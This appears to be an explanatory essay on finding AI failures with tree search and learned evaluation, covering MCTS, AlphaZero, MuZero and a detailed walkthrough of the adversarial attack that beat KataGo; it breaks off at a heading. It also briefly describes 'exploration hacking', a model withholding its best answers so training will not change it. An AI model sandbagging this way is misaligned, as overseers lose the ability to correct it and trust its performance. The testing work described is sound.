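# Finding failures in AI systems with tree search and learned evaluation when information is limited

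## How searching for a failure resembles playing a game

Search-based testing methods look for the conditions under which an AI system fails. One program, the searcher, tries sequences of inputs on the system under test, the target, and uses the results to choose what to try next. Engineers apply these methods to autonomous vehicles and aircraft collision avoidance systems, and researchers have also used them on Go programs and language models. A simpler method is to run the target many times under random conditions and count the failures. This works well when failures are common, but when a failure requires several unlikely events in a particular order, the target behaves normally in nearly all the random runs.

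The methods descend from programs that play board games. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the basic design of these programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. A chess program knows the rules, sees the whole board and can play out a line of moves with very little computation. Testers rarely have all of these advantages. A simulated drive may be slow to run, the simulator may hide its internal state, and a run that ends without a crash may not show how close it came to one. How much of the game-playing method still works under these conditions varies by system and has to be found by experiment.

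### A game against an opponent that never changes

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual set-up for machines such as cars and aircraft. The target operates in a simulated environment. At each time step the searcher chooses a disturbance, such as sensor noise, a change in the weather or another driver's lane change, and the simulator returns what happens next, including the target's reaction. A written requirement defines what must not happen. In one of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A run that breaks the requirement is a failure, which counts as a win for the searcher.

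A single run must be able to violate the requirement, as a collision violates "the car never collides". No finite recording can refute "the car eventually arrives", because the car might still arrive later. A tester who cares about arrival therefore adds a deadline, such as coming within 10 feet of the goal in the next 100 seconds.

The standard mathematical form for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $x$, a transition model $P(s' \mid s, x)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and a reward $R(s, x)$. There is often a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 as well, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the searcher can ignore how the run got there. The same parts appear in Go and in a test:

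| Part | In Go | In a test of a driving program |
|---|---|---|
| State | The stones on the board | Positions and speeds of everything on the road |
| Action | A legal move | A disturbance, such as the car in front braking |
| Transition | The rules and the opponent's reply | Simulated physics and the target's reaction |
| Reward | A win or a loss at the end | A failure, or a measure of how close the run came to one |

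Unlike a fixed target, a Go opponent plays to win, so a Go program has to prepare for the best reply it might meet. A fixed target gives whatever reply its own program produces, good or bad. The searcher can therefore treat the reply as part of the transition, which makes the search a one-player game. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) compares deterministic one-player games to puzzles, where success depends on the solver alone. The tester's job is easier in a deterministic simulator because a sequence that made the target fail once will make it fail on every replay. But the sequence may not make a different target fail, or the same target after an update.

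### Three tasks

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a whole sequence of disturbances, $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the resulting sequence of states, and $\psi$ is the requirement. The model $p(\mathbf{x})$, which comes from experts or recorded data, describes how likely $\mathbf{x}$ is in the real environment. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks.

Falsification looks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

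Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often the target will fail. Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over disturbances drawn from $p$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

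Suppose a target has three failing sequences, with probabilities of one in ten thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. A falsification search may return any of them, even the one-in-a-billion case, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. A most-likely-failure search should return the one-in-ten-thousand case. The failure probability is the sum of all three, about 0.000101. A tester who has found only one of the sequences cannot calculate it.

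A searcher can pursue the first two tasks with one score. In Corso and colleagues' version, a run that does not fail gets a score that measures how safe it was, and a run that fails gets minus its probability. Minimising this score steers the search toward less safe runs and then, once it finds a failure, toward more likely failures. Estimating $P_{\text{fail}}$ is harder because it requires many failures and a correction for having searched for them deliberately.

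All three tasks have counterparts in language models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for work close to them in its Alignment Project, a research funding programme. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* requests ways to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare for random sampling to catch. It also asks whether AI systems contain enough information to construct the contexts in which they would behave maliciously, which is falsification with a text as the disturbance. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a game against a fixed opponent, because it suggests training one player adversarially while holding the other player's policy constant. The aim is to detect "exploration hacking", in which a model withholds its best answers during training so that training will not change it. If the constant player's reward hardly falls, UK AISI would take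 that as evidence that the player had not been withholding its best answers.

Neither page mentions tree search. The institute's alignment red team asks for search more directly in a project list for the mentorship programme MATS. *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* calls for automated, adaptive methods that look for arbitrary misbehaviour, and proposes evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of promising inputs and varies them. The mentor who wrote the entry thinks this direction has had too little attention.

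### Monte Carlo tree search

Older chess programs examined every move, every reply to it, and so on down to some depth. The cost grows as a power of the number of moves available. Plaat puts that number at about 35 in the middle of a chess game and 200 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million lines in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2006, follows one line at a time instead and keeps statistics on how the lines turned out. It builds a tree in which each node stands for the situation after a particular sequence of steps, and each round of the algorithm has four parts:

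1. Selection. The algorithm starts at the root (the present situation) and walks down the stored tree, picking the branch with the best score at each node, until it reaches a node with an untried continuation.
2. Expansion. It adds one untried step to the tree as a new node.
3. Rollout. The simulator continues from the new node to the end of the run, with the remaining steps drawn at random or from some simple rule. These later steps do not enter the tree.
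4. Backup. The algorithm adds the result to the statistics of every node on the path back to the root. Each node's visit count goes up by one, and its win count goes up if the run was a win.

A typical search takes 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, according to Plaat. A game program then plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a high rate can come from a few lucky runs.

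Testing calls for some changes to the search used in games. Corso and colleagues note that a tester can take the best run found so far or, when runs are long, commit to the best first disturbance and start a new search from there. Many disturbances, such as steering angles, are continuous, and a tree node cannot have a branch for each of infinitely many values. Testers therefore either choose a few representative values from the range or sample a new value each time they add a branch.

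The score in the selection step decides where the effort goes. The most common choice is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

$$\text{UCT}(j) = \frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of wins through branch $j$, $n_j$ the number of visits to that branch, $n$ the number of visits to its parent, and $C$ a constant that the user sets. The fraction on the left is the win rate. The term on the right is larger for branches with fewer visits.

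Plaat works through a small case with $C = 1$. Two branches, a and b, have each had one run; a won and b lost. Branch a scores $1/1 + \sqrt{\ln 2 / 1} = 1.83$ and b scores $0/1 + \sqrt{\ln 2 / 1} = 0.83$, so the next run goes through a. If a keeps winning, its score falls toward 1 while b's rises. When a has nine wins from nine visits, the scores are 1.51 for a and 1.52 for b, so the eleventh run goes through b even though b lost its only run.

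The constant matters a good deal. Świechowski and colleagues recommend trying $C = \sqrt{2}$ first when results lie between 0 and 1, and with that value b gets its second run after only five wins for a. With $C = 0.1$, a value some Go programs start from, b would not get a second run in any feasible number of runs if a kept winning. Plaat also reports experiments in which MCTS simplified a large polynomial, where the best results came at a $C$ of about 0.4 with 300 rounds and between 0.7 and 1.2 with 3,000 rounds. A tester who can do only a few runs should probably explore less, although this means missing more failures.

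Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* and proved that its estimates converge on the right values as runs accumulate. Convergence can take a long time, however, which is a problem for testers. UCT comes from the mathematics of slot machines with several arms, and one of Plaat's examples resembles the search for rare failures. One arm pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1, and the other pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The second arm pays twice as much per pull on average, yet fifty pulls of it return nothing about 90 percent of the time. A branch that contains one rare failure among thousands of harmless runs has similarly poor statistics, so MCTS will mostly search elsewhere unless something other than the final result distinguishes that branch.

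### Why the search needs an evaluation

Suppose a target fails only if the searcher picks one particular disturbance out of ten at each of eight steps. Only one of the $10^8$ possible sequences causes a failure, so random sampling finds it once in 100 million runs on average.

Now give the searcher a reliable signal after each step that shows whether the latest disturbance was the right one. It needs at most ten trials to settle the first step, ten more to settle the second, and so on, which makes at most 80 trials in all. If the signal comes less often, the searcher has to guess several steps at once:

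| The signal comes after | Trials needed at most |
|---|---|
| every step | 8 × 10 = 80 |
| every second step | 4 × 100 = 400 |
| every fourth step | 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 |
| the eighth step only | 100,000,000 |

The last row is plain enumeration, which tries the sequences without repeats and takes 50 million runs on average, half as many as random sampling. MCTS does no better while every run returns 0, because every win rate in the UCT formula is then 0 too, and the exploration term sends each new run to the branch with the fewest visits. The tree therefore grows evenly. After 10,000 rounds, the top of Plaat's typical range, the chance of having hit the failure is about 1 in 10,000.

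In practice the signal usually comes from measuring how close a run came to failing. For collisions, the measure is commonly miss distance, the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the run. A more general measure, called robustness, applies to requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. Robustness is positive when the run satisfied the requirement and negative when the run broke it. For the two-aircraft rule, the robustness at each moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and the robustness of the whole run is the lowest of these values. Aircraft that pass 520 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically score 20, a near miss. At 450 and 60 feet they score −40, a failure.

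Such measures are much less dependable than the signal in the eight-step example. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness. Under the aircraft rule, for example, if the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 2,500 whether they are 400 feet apart vertically or at the same height, so the searcher cannot tell from the score that bringing them level was progress. Putting the variables on a common scale helps, but the tester has to know their ranges. A measure can also mislead the search. Two aircraft may have to move apart before a turn brings them together, and a searcher that always favored shorter distances would drop that branch early. One purpose of the exploration term in UCT is to guard against this.

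A tree search also has to evaluate unfinished sequences, but miss distance describes a completed run. One option is to use rollouts. Another is to calculate the best and worst robustness the whole run could still end with, given the part already simulated. Las Vegas tree search, one of the algorithms in the survey, abandons a sequence as soon as those bounds rule out a failure and stops with a result as soon as they guarantee one. A third option is to train a neural network to predict the outcome from the situation so far, as the strongest Go programs do.

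### What the searcher may lack

Corso and colleagues classify systems by how much of their inner workings a tester can use. A white-box system has an analytical or formal description that the tester can reason about. A black-box system has no such description, or one too complex to be useful, so the tester can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box access lies in between. For example, a tester might see the probabilities a neural network gives to its possible actions, but not its weights. The category depends on the tester's method as well as the access they are given. Formal verification can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but it does not scale to networks with millions or billions of parameters, so a tester with access to every weight may still treat the system as a black box.

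Unlike a white-box proof, black-box search cannot show that no failure exists. If it finds nothing, confidence in the target grows with the number and spread of the runs. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of this research lists how sure a tester can then be as an open question.

Access to the simulator is separate from access to the target. Some planning algorithms need to read the simulator's state or restart it from a chosen point. MCTS needs neither, because it can begin every run from the same initial state and identify each node by the list of disturbances that led there. The Stanford AI Lab recommends it for the settings with the least information for this reason. However, starting over each time means simulating the same steps repeatedly. In the eight-step example, a searcher that must replay each sequence from the start simulates up to 360 steps, while one that can save its place simulates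 80. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) presents a way to reduce this repetition, tested on a self-driving car with a neural-network controller. The method treats the controller as a black box but re-simulates only part of the trajectory at each iteration, and it outperformed the alternatives in the paper's experiments.

A searcher may therefore be worse off than a chess program in several ways, and each one damages a different part of the method:

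- Without a signal of progress, selection has nothing to go on and the search turns into enumeration.
- Without cheap runs, the statistics stay thin. At one minute per run, 10,000 rounds take about a week.
- Without the target's internals, the searcher cannot calculate how the target will react and has to run it each time to find out.
- Without the full state, the searcher cannot tell whether two situations that look alike really are alike, so what it learned in one may mislead it in the other.
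- Without the rules, there is no simulator to produce the next state. The searcher then has to experiment on the real system or learn a model of it from past experience.

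## From AlphaGo to MuZero: what search achieved in games, with and without the rules

Go programs had nearly everything that testers of AI systems tend to lack. DeepMind's programs from 2015 to 2019 therefore show what tree search and learned evaluation can do in good conditions. The last of them, MuZero, was not given the rules, and later studies of it measured how much worse search performs when it runs inside a learned model.

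### How a network guides the search

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its policy network gave each move a probability, and its value network estimated who would win from a position. MCTS used the policy to concentrate on likely moves. It scored each new position in the tree by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout.

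Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged the two networks into one and dropped the rollouts. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself, starting from random play. For a position $s$ its network returns a pair $(\mathbf{p}, v)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ lists the move probabilities and $v$ predicts the winner. Training repeats a cycle:

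1. In each position the program runs a search of 1,600 rounds, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and chooses its move according to the visit counts.
2. At the end of the game it stores every position together with the search's move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ (based on the visits) and the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to bring $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ closer to $z$.
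4. The new network guides the next searches.

The third step minimises the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. The cycle works because a search usually picks stronger moves than the bare network, which gives the network better moves to imitate. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero used the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

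In the selection step, these programs replace UCT with a rule called PUCT, which picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through move $a$, and replaces UCT's win rate. $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the move, the sum counts the visits to all moves from $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the prior probability that the policy gave the move.

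UCT's exploration bonus depends only on visit counts. It is infinite for an unvisited branch, so UCT tries every branch once before it tries any branch twice. PUCT's bonus is finite and proportional to the prior. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) gives 2 as a typical value of $c_{\text{puct}}$. Suppose that we use this value, that the leading move has an average evaluation of 0.5, and that unvisited moves count as 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. A move with a prior of 0.4 then gets its first visit within a few runs. A move with a prior of 0.001 isn't visited until $2 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{n}$ exceeds 0.5, which takes more than 62,500 runs, about 39 times AlphaGo Zero's budget.

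This saves a lot of effort in Go, where UCT would need about 200 runs to try each move once. It is also a risk for a tester, because the policy may assign a very low probability to the disturbance that triggers a failure. During training, AlphaGo Zero partly guarded against this kind of oversight by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25 percent, so that any move might get a visit.

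A value network could replace rollouts because a single rollout, which ends in a win or a loss, carries little information. If the chance of winning is 50 percent, the average of 100 rollouts still has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Rollouts are also biased, because their weak moves can lose a position that a good player would win. The value network learns from the results of millions of games between strong players, so a single evaluation estimates the result under strong play. It makes mistakes, but the search averages over many positions below each move, and some of the mistakes cancel.

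AlphaGo Zero, which dropped rollouts, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and kept rollouts, but it also started from human games, so it is hard to say how much AlphaGo Zero gained from dropping them. In a test, a rollout has an advantage over a value network because it runs the actual target and may end in an actual failure. A tester who relies on a value network still has to run the most promising sequences to the end.

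### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues rated their programs on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. A player rated $D$ points below the opponent can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

per game. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played the move with the highest prior. The gap is 2,130 points, so $E$ is about 0.0000047, or one win in 211,000 games.

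The figure of 211,000 games is extrapolated through players of intermediate strength, and the formula could be well off over such a large gap. It does work for smaller gaps. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89.

Even without search, the network was still a strong player. It could expect to win about 37 percent of its games against AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 graphics processors and had a rating of 3,144. The network evidently learns much of what search finds during training.

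Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On the largest board, a network given ten times as much training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search compute to play at the same strength, down to a minimum of one node. For a network of fixed size, this would cut a 64-node search to about 4 nodes. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

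The exchange rate comes from a small game with a perfect simulator, and I would not expect the same number elsewhere.

Training also needs simulator runs, so for a tester with a slow simulator, training is worthwhile only if many later searches can use the result.

Theorem proving shows a similar pattern. *Reap* (2026) describes a model that searches for mathematical proofs in the language Lean. With search limits of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 simulations, the model solved 188, 194 and 195 of 244 test problems, respectively. Errors in a simulator cannot explain why the gains from search levelled off, because Lean checks every proof step exactly. Reinforcement learning improved the results substantially and made the search trees much smaller.

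### Playing without the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules in three places: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves at each node, and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a learned model. MuZero's model consists of three functions:

- The representation function $h$ turns past observations, such as recent board positions or the last 32 screen images of a video game, into a hidden state: $s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t)$.
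- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the immediate reward and the next hidden state: $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: $(\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$.

A search applies $h$ once, to the current situation. It then uses $g$ to add nodes to the tree and $f$ to evaluate them, without consulting the real game.

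To train the model, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and applies $g$ five times in a row, using the actions the player took. It then compares the predicted rewards with the observed ones, the predicted values with the later results, and the predicted policies with the move probabilities from the searches. The training does not require a hidden state to resemble a board or a screen. A similar model for a driving test might predict that a run is heading for a collision without representing where the cars are, which would make its predictions hard for an engineer to check.

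| Domain | Simulations per search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 800 | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero |
| Chess and shogi | 800 | Equal to AlphaZero |
| 57 Atari video games | 50 | Median score of 2,041 percent of a human tester's, against 1,921 percent for the previous best program |

In Go, MuZero searched with its learned model as effectively as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator, even at 10 seconds per move, a hundred times the search time used in training. In Atari, the gains from search stopped at around 100 simulations, and the policy did well with hardly any search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the gains stopped because the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model.

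MuZero was not given the rules, but it still trained on the real game. The environment enforced the rules in every training game, supplied the final result or the score, and provided the legal moves at the root of each search. In the board games, the program trained on a store of its most recent million games. In Atari it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play. MuZero Reanalyze, a version that needed less data, repeated its searches on old games with the newest network. It reached a median human-normalized score of 731 percent with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. The board games and most of the Atari screens also showed the player nearly everything that mattered, and the paper does not cover poker or other games with hidden cards.

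Few testers could collect that much experience. At one minute per run, a million runs would take almost two years. Illegal moves are another difficulty, because MuZero does not exclude them below the root of its search tree and relies on the network having learned that they never occur. This does little harm in a game, because the program plays only the first move of its plan and then searches again. But a tester needs the whole sequence, so one impossible disturbance in it makes the predicted failure useless.

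### How a learned model misleads a search

*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) divides the error of a MuZero-style search into three parts:

$$Q^{\star} - Q_b = \underbrace{(Q^{\star} - Q^{\text{mod}})}_{\text{model bias}} + \underbrace{(Q^{\text{mod}} - \mathbb{E}[Q_b])}_{\text{evaluation bias}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[Q_b] - Q_b)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

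$Q^{\star}$ is the true value of an option, $Q^{\text{mod}}$ is the value it would have if the learned model were correct, and $Q_b$ is the search's estimate. At a given search depth, extra simulations reduce the sampling error but not the two biases.

Model bias grows as a search looks further ahead, since each prediction starts from the previous one. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in three simple environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents in each and compared the rewards the models predicted with those the agents received. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect. Errors grew steadily over five or ten steps, even when an agent followed its usual behaviour.

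He et al. also found that the model predicted rewards less accurately for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They tested this by listing every possible sequence of four or eight actions from a given state and ranking the sequences by that likelihood. They then removed the policy's guidance and let MCTS search the learned model, with rollouts in place of the value network. In Cart Pole this did much worse than the same search in the true simulator, and in Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. The policy's guidance helped because it kept the search among action sequences that the model could predict.

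These were small experiments, and MuZero's results in Go show that a learned model can support long searches if it is trained on enough experience. But the finding is a problem for testers, because a rare failure usually lies on an unlikely sequence of disturbances, where the model has the least training data. A policy that keeps the search in situations well covered by that data will also tend to keep it away from the failure.

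*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a planner as an adversary of its own model. The planner looks for action sequences with a high predicted return, and some of these score highly only because the model is wrong. In a test, such errors would appear as failures that exist only in the model. The tester can expose them by replaying each sequence on the real target, but replaying does not help find failures in the target that the model does not predict.

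A poor evaluation function can harm search as much as a poor model. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for controlling simulated robots, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 samples many three-step action sequences and chooses among them, and this search improves its results on most tasks. MR.Q normally acts without search. When the researchers added the same search to MR.Q, its average score on one group of tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67, although its learned model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's.

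The cause was overestimation. MR.Q's value function had learned to evaluate the actions of MR.Q's policy, but the search chose other actions and favoured those the function overvalued. Chang and colleagues then trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, which raised the score to 1.54, slightly better than without search. On humanoid robots with hands, the score rose from 0.31 without search to 0.58. On a third group of tasks, however, the repaired search scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.84 that MR.Q reached without search. A tester could use the same method to avoid wasting runs on false leads, at the risk of dropping a real lead that only one of the ten functions rates highly.

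### Learned simulators since 2025

MuZero's direct successors extended it to games with chance events and to large or continuous sets of actions. More recent learned models differ from it mainly in scale and data source. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings. Its policy practised inside a learned model and never played the real game during training. Recordings can replace some of the live experience that MuZero needed, but a tester's recordings may contain few or no failures.

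Developers have also begun using learned models as simulators for testing. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind adapted a video generator to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after each movement. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

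The team then used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour by running the policy in generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without removing the scissors lying on it. Both behaviours recurred when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props. However, the simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

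In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) address two of the remaining problems, long runs and the need for human scoring. They train their video model to handle its own earlier errors and use a second model to score the result. Their scores correlated at 0.989 with scores from real robots.

Such correlations are weak evidence about rare failures because they concern average success rates, which depend mostly on common events. A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get a one-in-a-million event wrong. The Google DeepMind team also generated its hazardous scenes without tree search, so its results do not show how reliable a learned video simulator would be under a search that exploits its errors. A tester who uses a language model to simulate conversations has the same problem.

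### Traps, and why rare failures resemble them

MCTS can miss an important line even when the simulator is perfect. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied shallow traps in chess, which are moves after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. About 12 percent of the positions they took from 47 half-moves into grandmaster games contained such a trap.

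The researchers gave UCT as much search effort as a conventional chess search needs to find the trap, and recorded how it valued the moves. On their scale a certain loss is −1, so every trap move should have come out close to −1:

| Level of the trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
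| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

In level-5 and level-7 traps, UCT rated a losing move almost as highly as its top choice. More search effort did not reliably help. When UCT started inside the trap with ten times the effort of the conventional search, it identified the level-3 trap, but its value for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15, and it found the level-7 trap only in some runs. It spent most of its time on positions deeper than the forced win.

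Averaging explains much of this. Suppose one of the opponent's 30 replies wins and the other 29 lead to even positions. The true value of the position is −1, because a good opponent will choose the winning reply, but the average over all 30 is about −0.03. UCT's average moves toward −1 only after the search has found the winning reply and started visiting it more than the others. If the opponent has to find the one correct move out of 30 at every turn, random play completes a level-3 trap once in 900 attempts and a level-5 trap once in 27,000.

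Ramanujan and colleagues consider such traps very unlikely in Go, where the player with more territory wins and games rarely end abruptly. They see this as one reason MCTS succeeded in Go long before it did in chess. However, the later defeats of the Go program KataGo show that strong Go programs also have blind spots.

A rare failure is like a trap in chess, where one continuation is bad and many others are harmless. Averaging over the continuations hides the bad one, which leads a chess program to play a losing move and a testing search to abandon the branch that contains the failure.

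The tester has one advantage over a chess player, who needs an answer to every defence: when the target is fixed and deterministic, a single failing sequence is enough. The searcher can therefore record the best result found in each branch instead of the average, so that later safe runs do not lower the score of a branch that produced a failure or a near miss. This helps only after some run has come close to the failure.

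The near misses may also mislead the search. Orseau and Munos analyse an artificial problem in which the searcher chooses at each of $D$ steps whether to stop or go on. Stopping at once gives almost the full reward, the reward for stopping falls with each further step, and only going on to the very end gives the full reward of 1. With 20 steps, equal priors and $c_{\text{puct}} = 4$, AlphaZero's selection rule needs more than $10^{77}$ runs to reach the end, according to their formula. (The paper prints an even larger number, but getting it requires natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.) Trying every sequence of 20 choices would take about a million runs.

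The example is a worst case, and a good policy would avoid it by giving "go on" a high prior. The bound also does not apply to an algorithm that never repeats a finished run, and avoiding repeats is easy in a deterministic simulator. If the sequences are short, a tester can avoid the problem by trying them all.

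## KataGo: how a searching adversary beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero does, and by 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary plays like a beginner, but it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans.

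There were good reasons to expect the attempt to fail. Self-play already searches for weaknesses, because any easily found exploit will turn up in the training games and the program will learn to counter it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool, and none is known to have exploited the weaknesses the adversary found.

### Training against a frozen target

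Wang and colleagues gave the adversary gray-box access, so it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the move probabilities and value estimate. KataGo did not learn during the attack.

The adversary trained in the AlphaZero style, except that it played KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from positions on its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

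The tree search also had to change. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves it would, so it rates a trap as a wasted move whenever it can find the way out. Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) takes the opponent's replies from the target instead. In the basic version, A-MCTS-S, the search uses PUCT to select moves on the adversary's turns. On KataGo's turns, it queries KataGo's policy network and samples a move from the resulting probabilities. Because KataGo is fixed, the search optimises only the adversary's choices, as in a one-player game.

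A-MCTS-S predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, it plays better than its policy alone, so A-MCTS-S underestimates it. A second version, A-MCTS-R, corrects this by running a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits in each KataGo search. If the adversary makes 600 visits and KataGo makes 4,096, choosing one move can take about 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R for comparisons.

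The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40, and it started from random weights. At first it lost practically every game against a strong KataGo, so it could learn nothing from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method provided part of the missing signal, because it also trains the network to predict other facts about a game, such as which player will own each point on the board. The adversary could learn to predict these from games it lost.

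The rest came from a curriculum of stronger and stronger targets. KataGo's developers publish its old networks, and the adversary began by playing against an early one. The curriculum for the second attack had 28 stages. Eleven used networks of increasing strength, playing without search. The other 17 used the strongest network with more and more visits, from 2 to 131,072. The adversary moved up when it won more than half its games, or more than three quarters once the target was searching.

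### The passing trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The first adversary claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in the experiment have no such step, so KataGo gets no points for an empty area that still contains enemy stones. KataGo passed anyway, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

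The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and expected to win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by about 86 points one move later.

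Wang and colleagues answer the objection that KataGo was only passing as a sensible human would. They say that KataGo had trained under these rules, that they had configured it to use them, and that its optional features for human-style play were switched off. Still, a small amount of search removes most of the weakness. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo made 8 visits per move. Switching the adversary to A-MCTS-R raised it to 88 percent, but at 16 visits even A-MCTS-R won only 8 percent of games.

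Simple scripts could exploit the same habit. A script that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as white against KataGo without search, and an older KataGo network lost every game to a script that played completely random moves. None of the scripts did well once KataGo searched with 4 visits.

The researchers then patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, but the patch created a new weakness. In a position called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move may be to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions against the patched KataGo, which had to play on and lose its stones.

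### The cyclic attack

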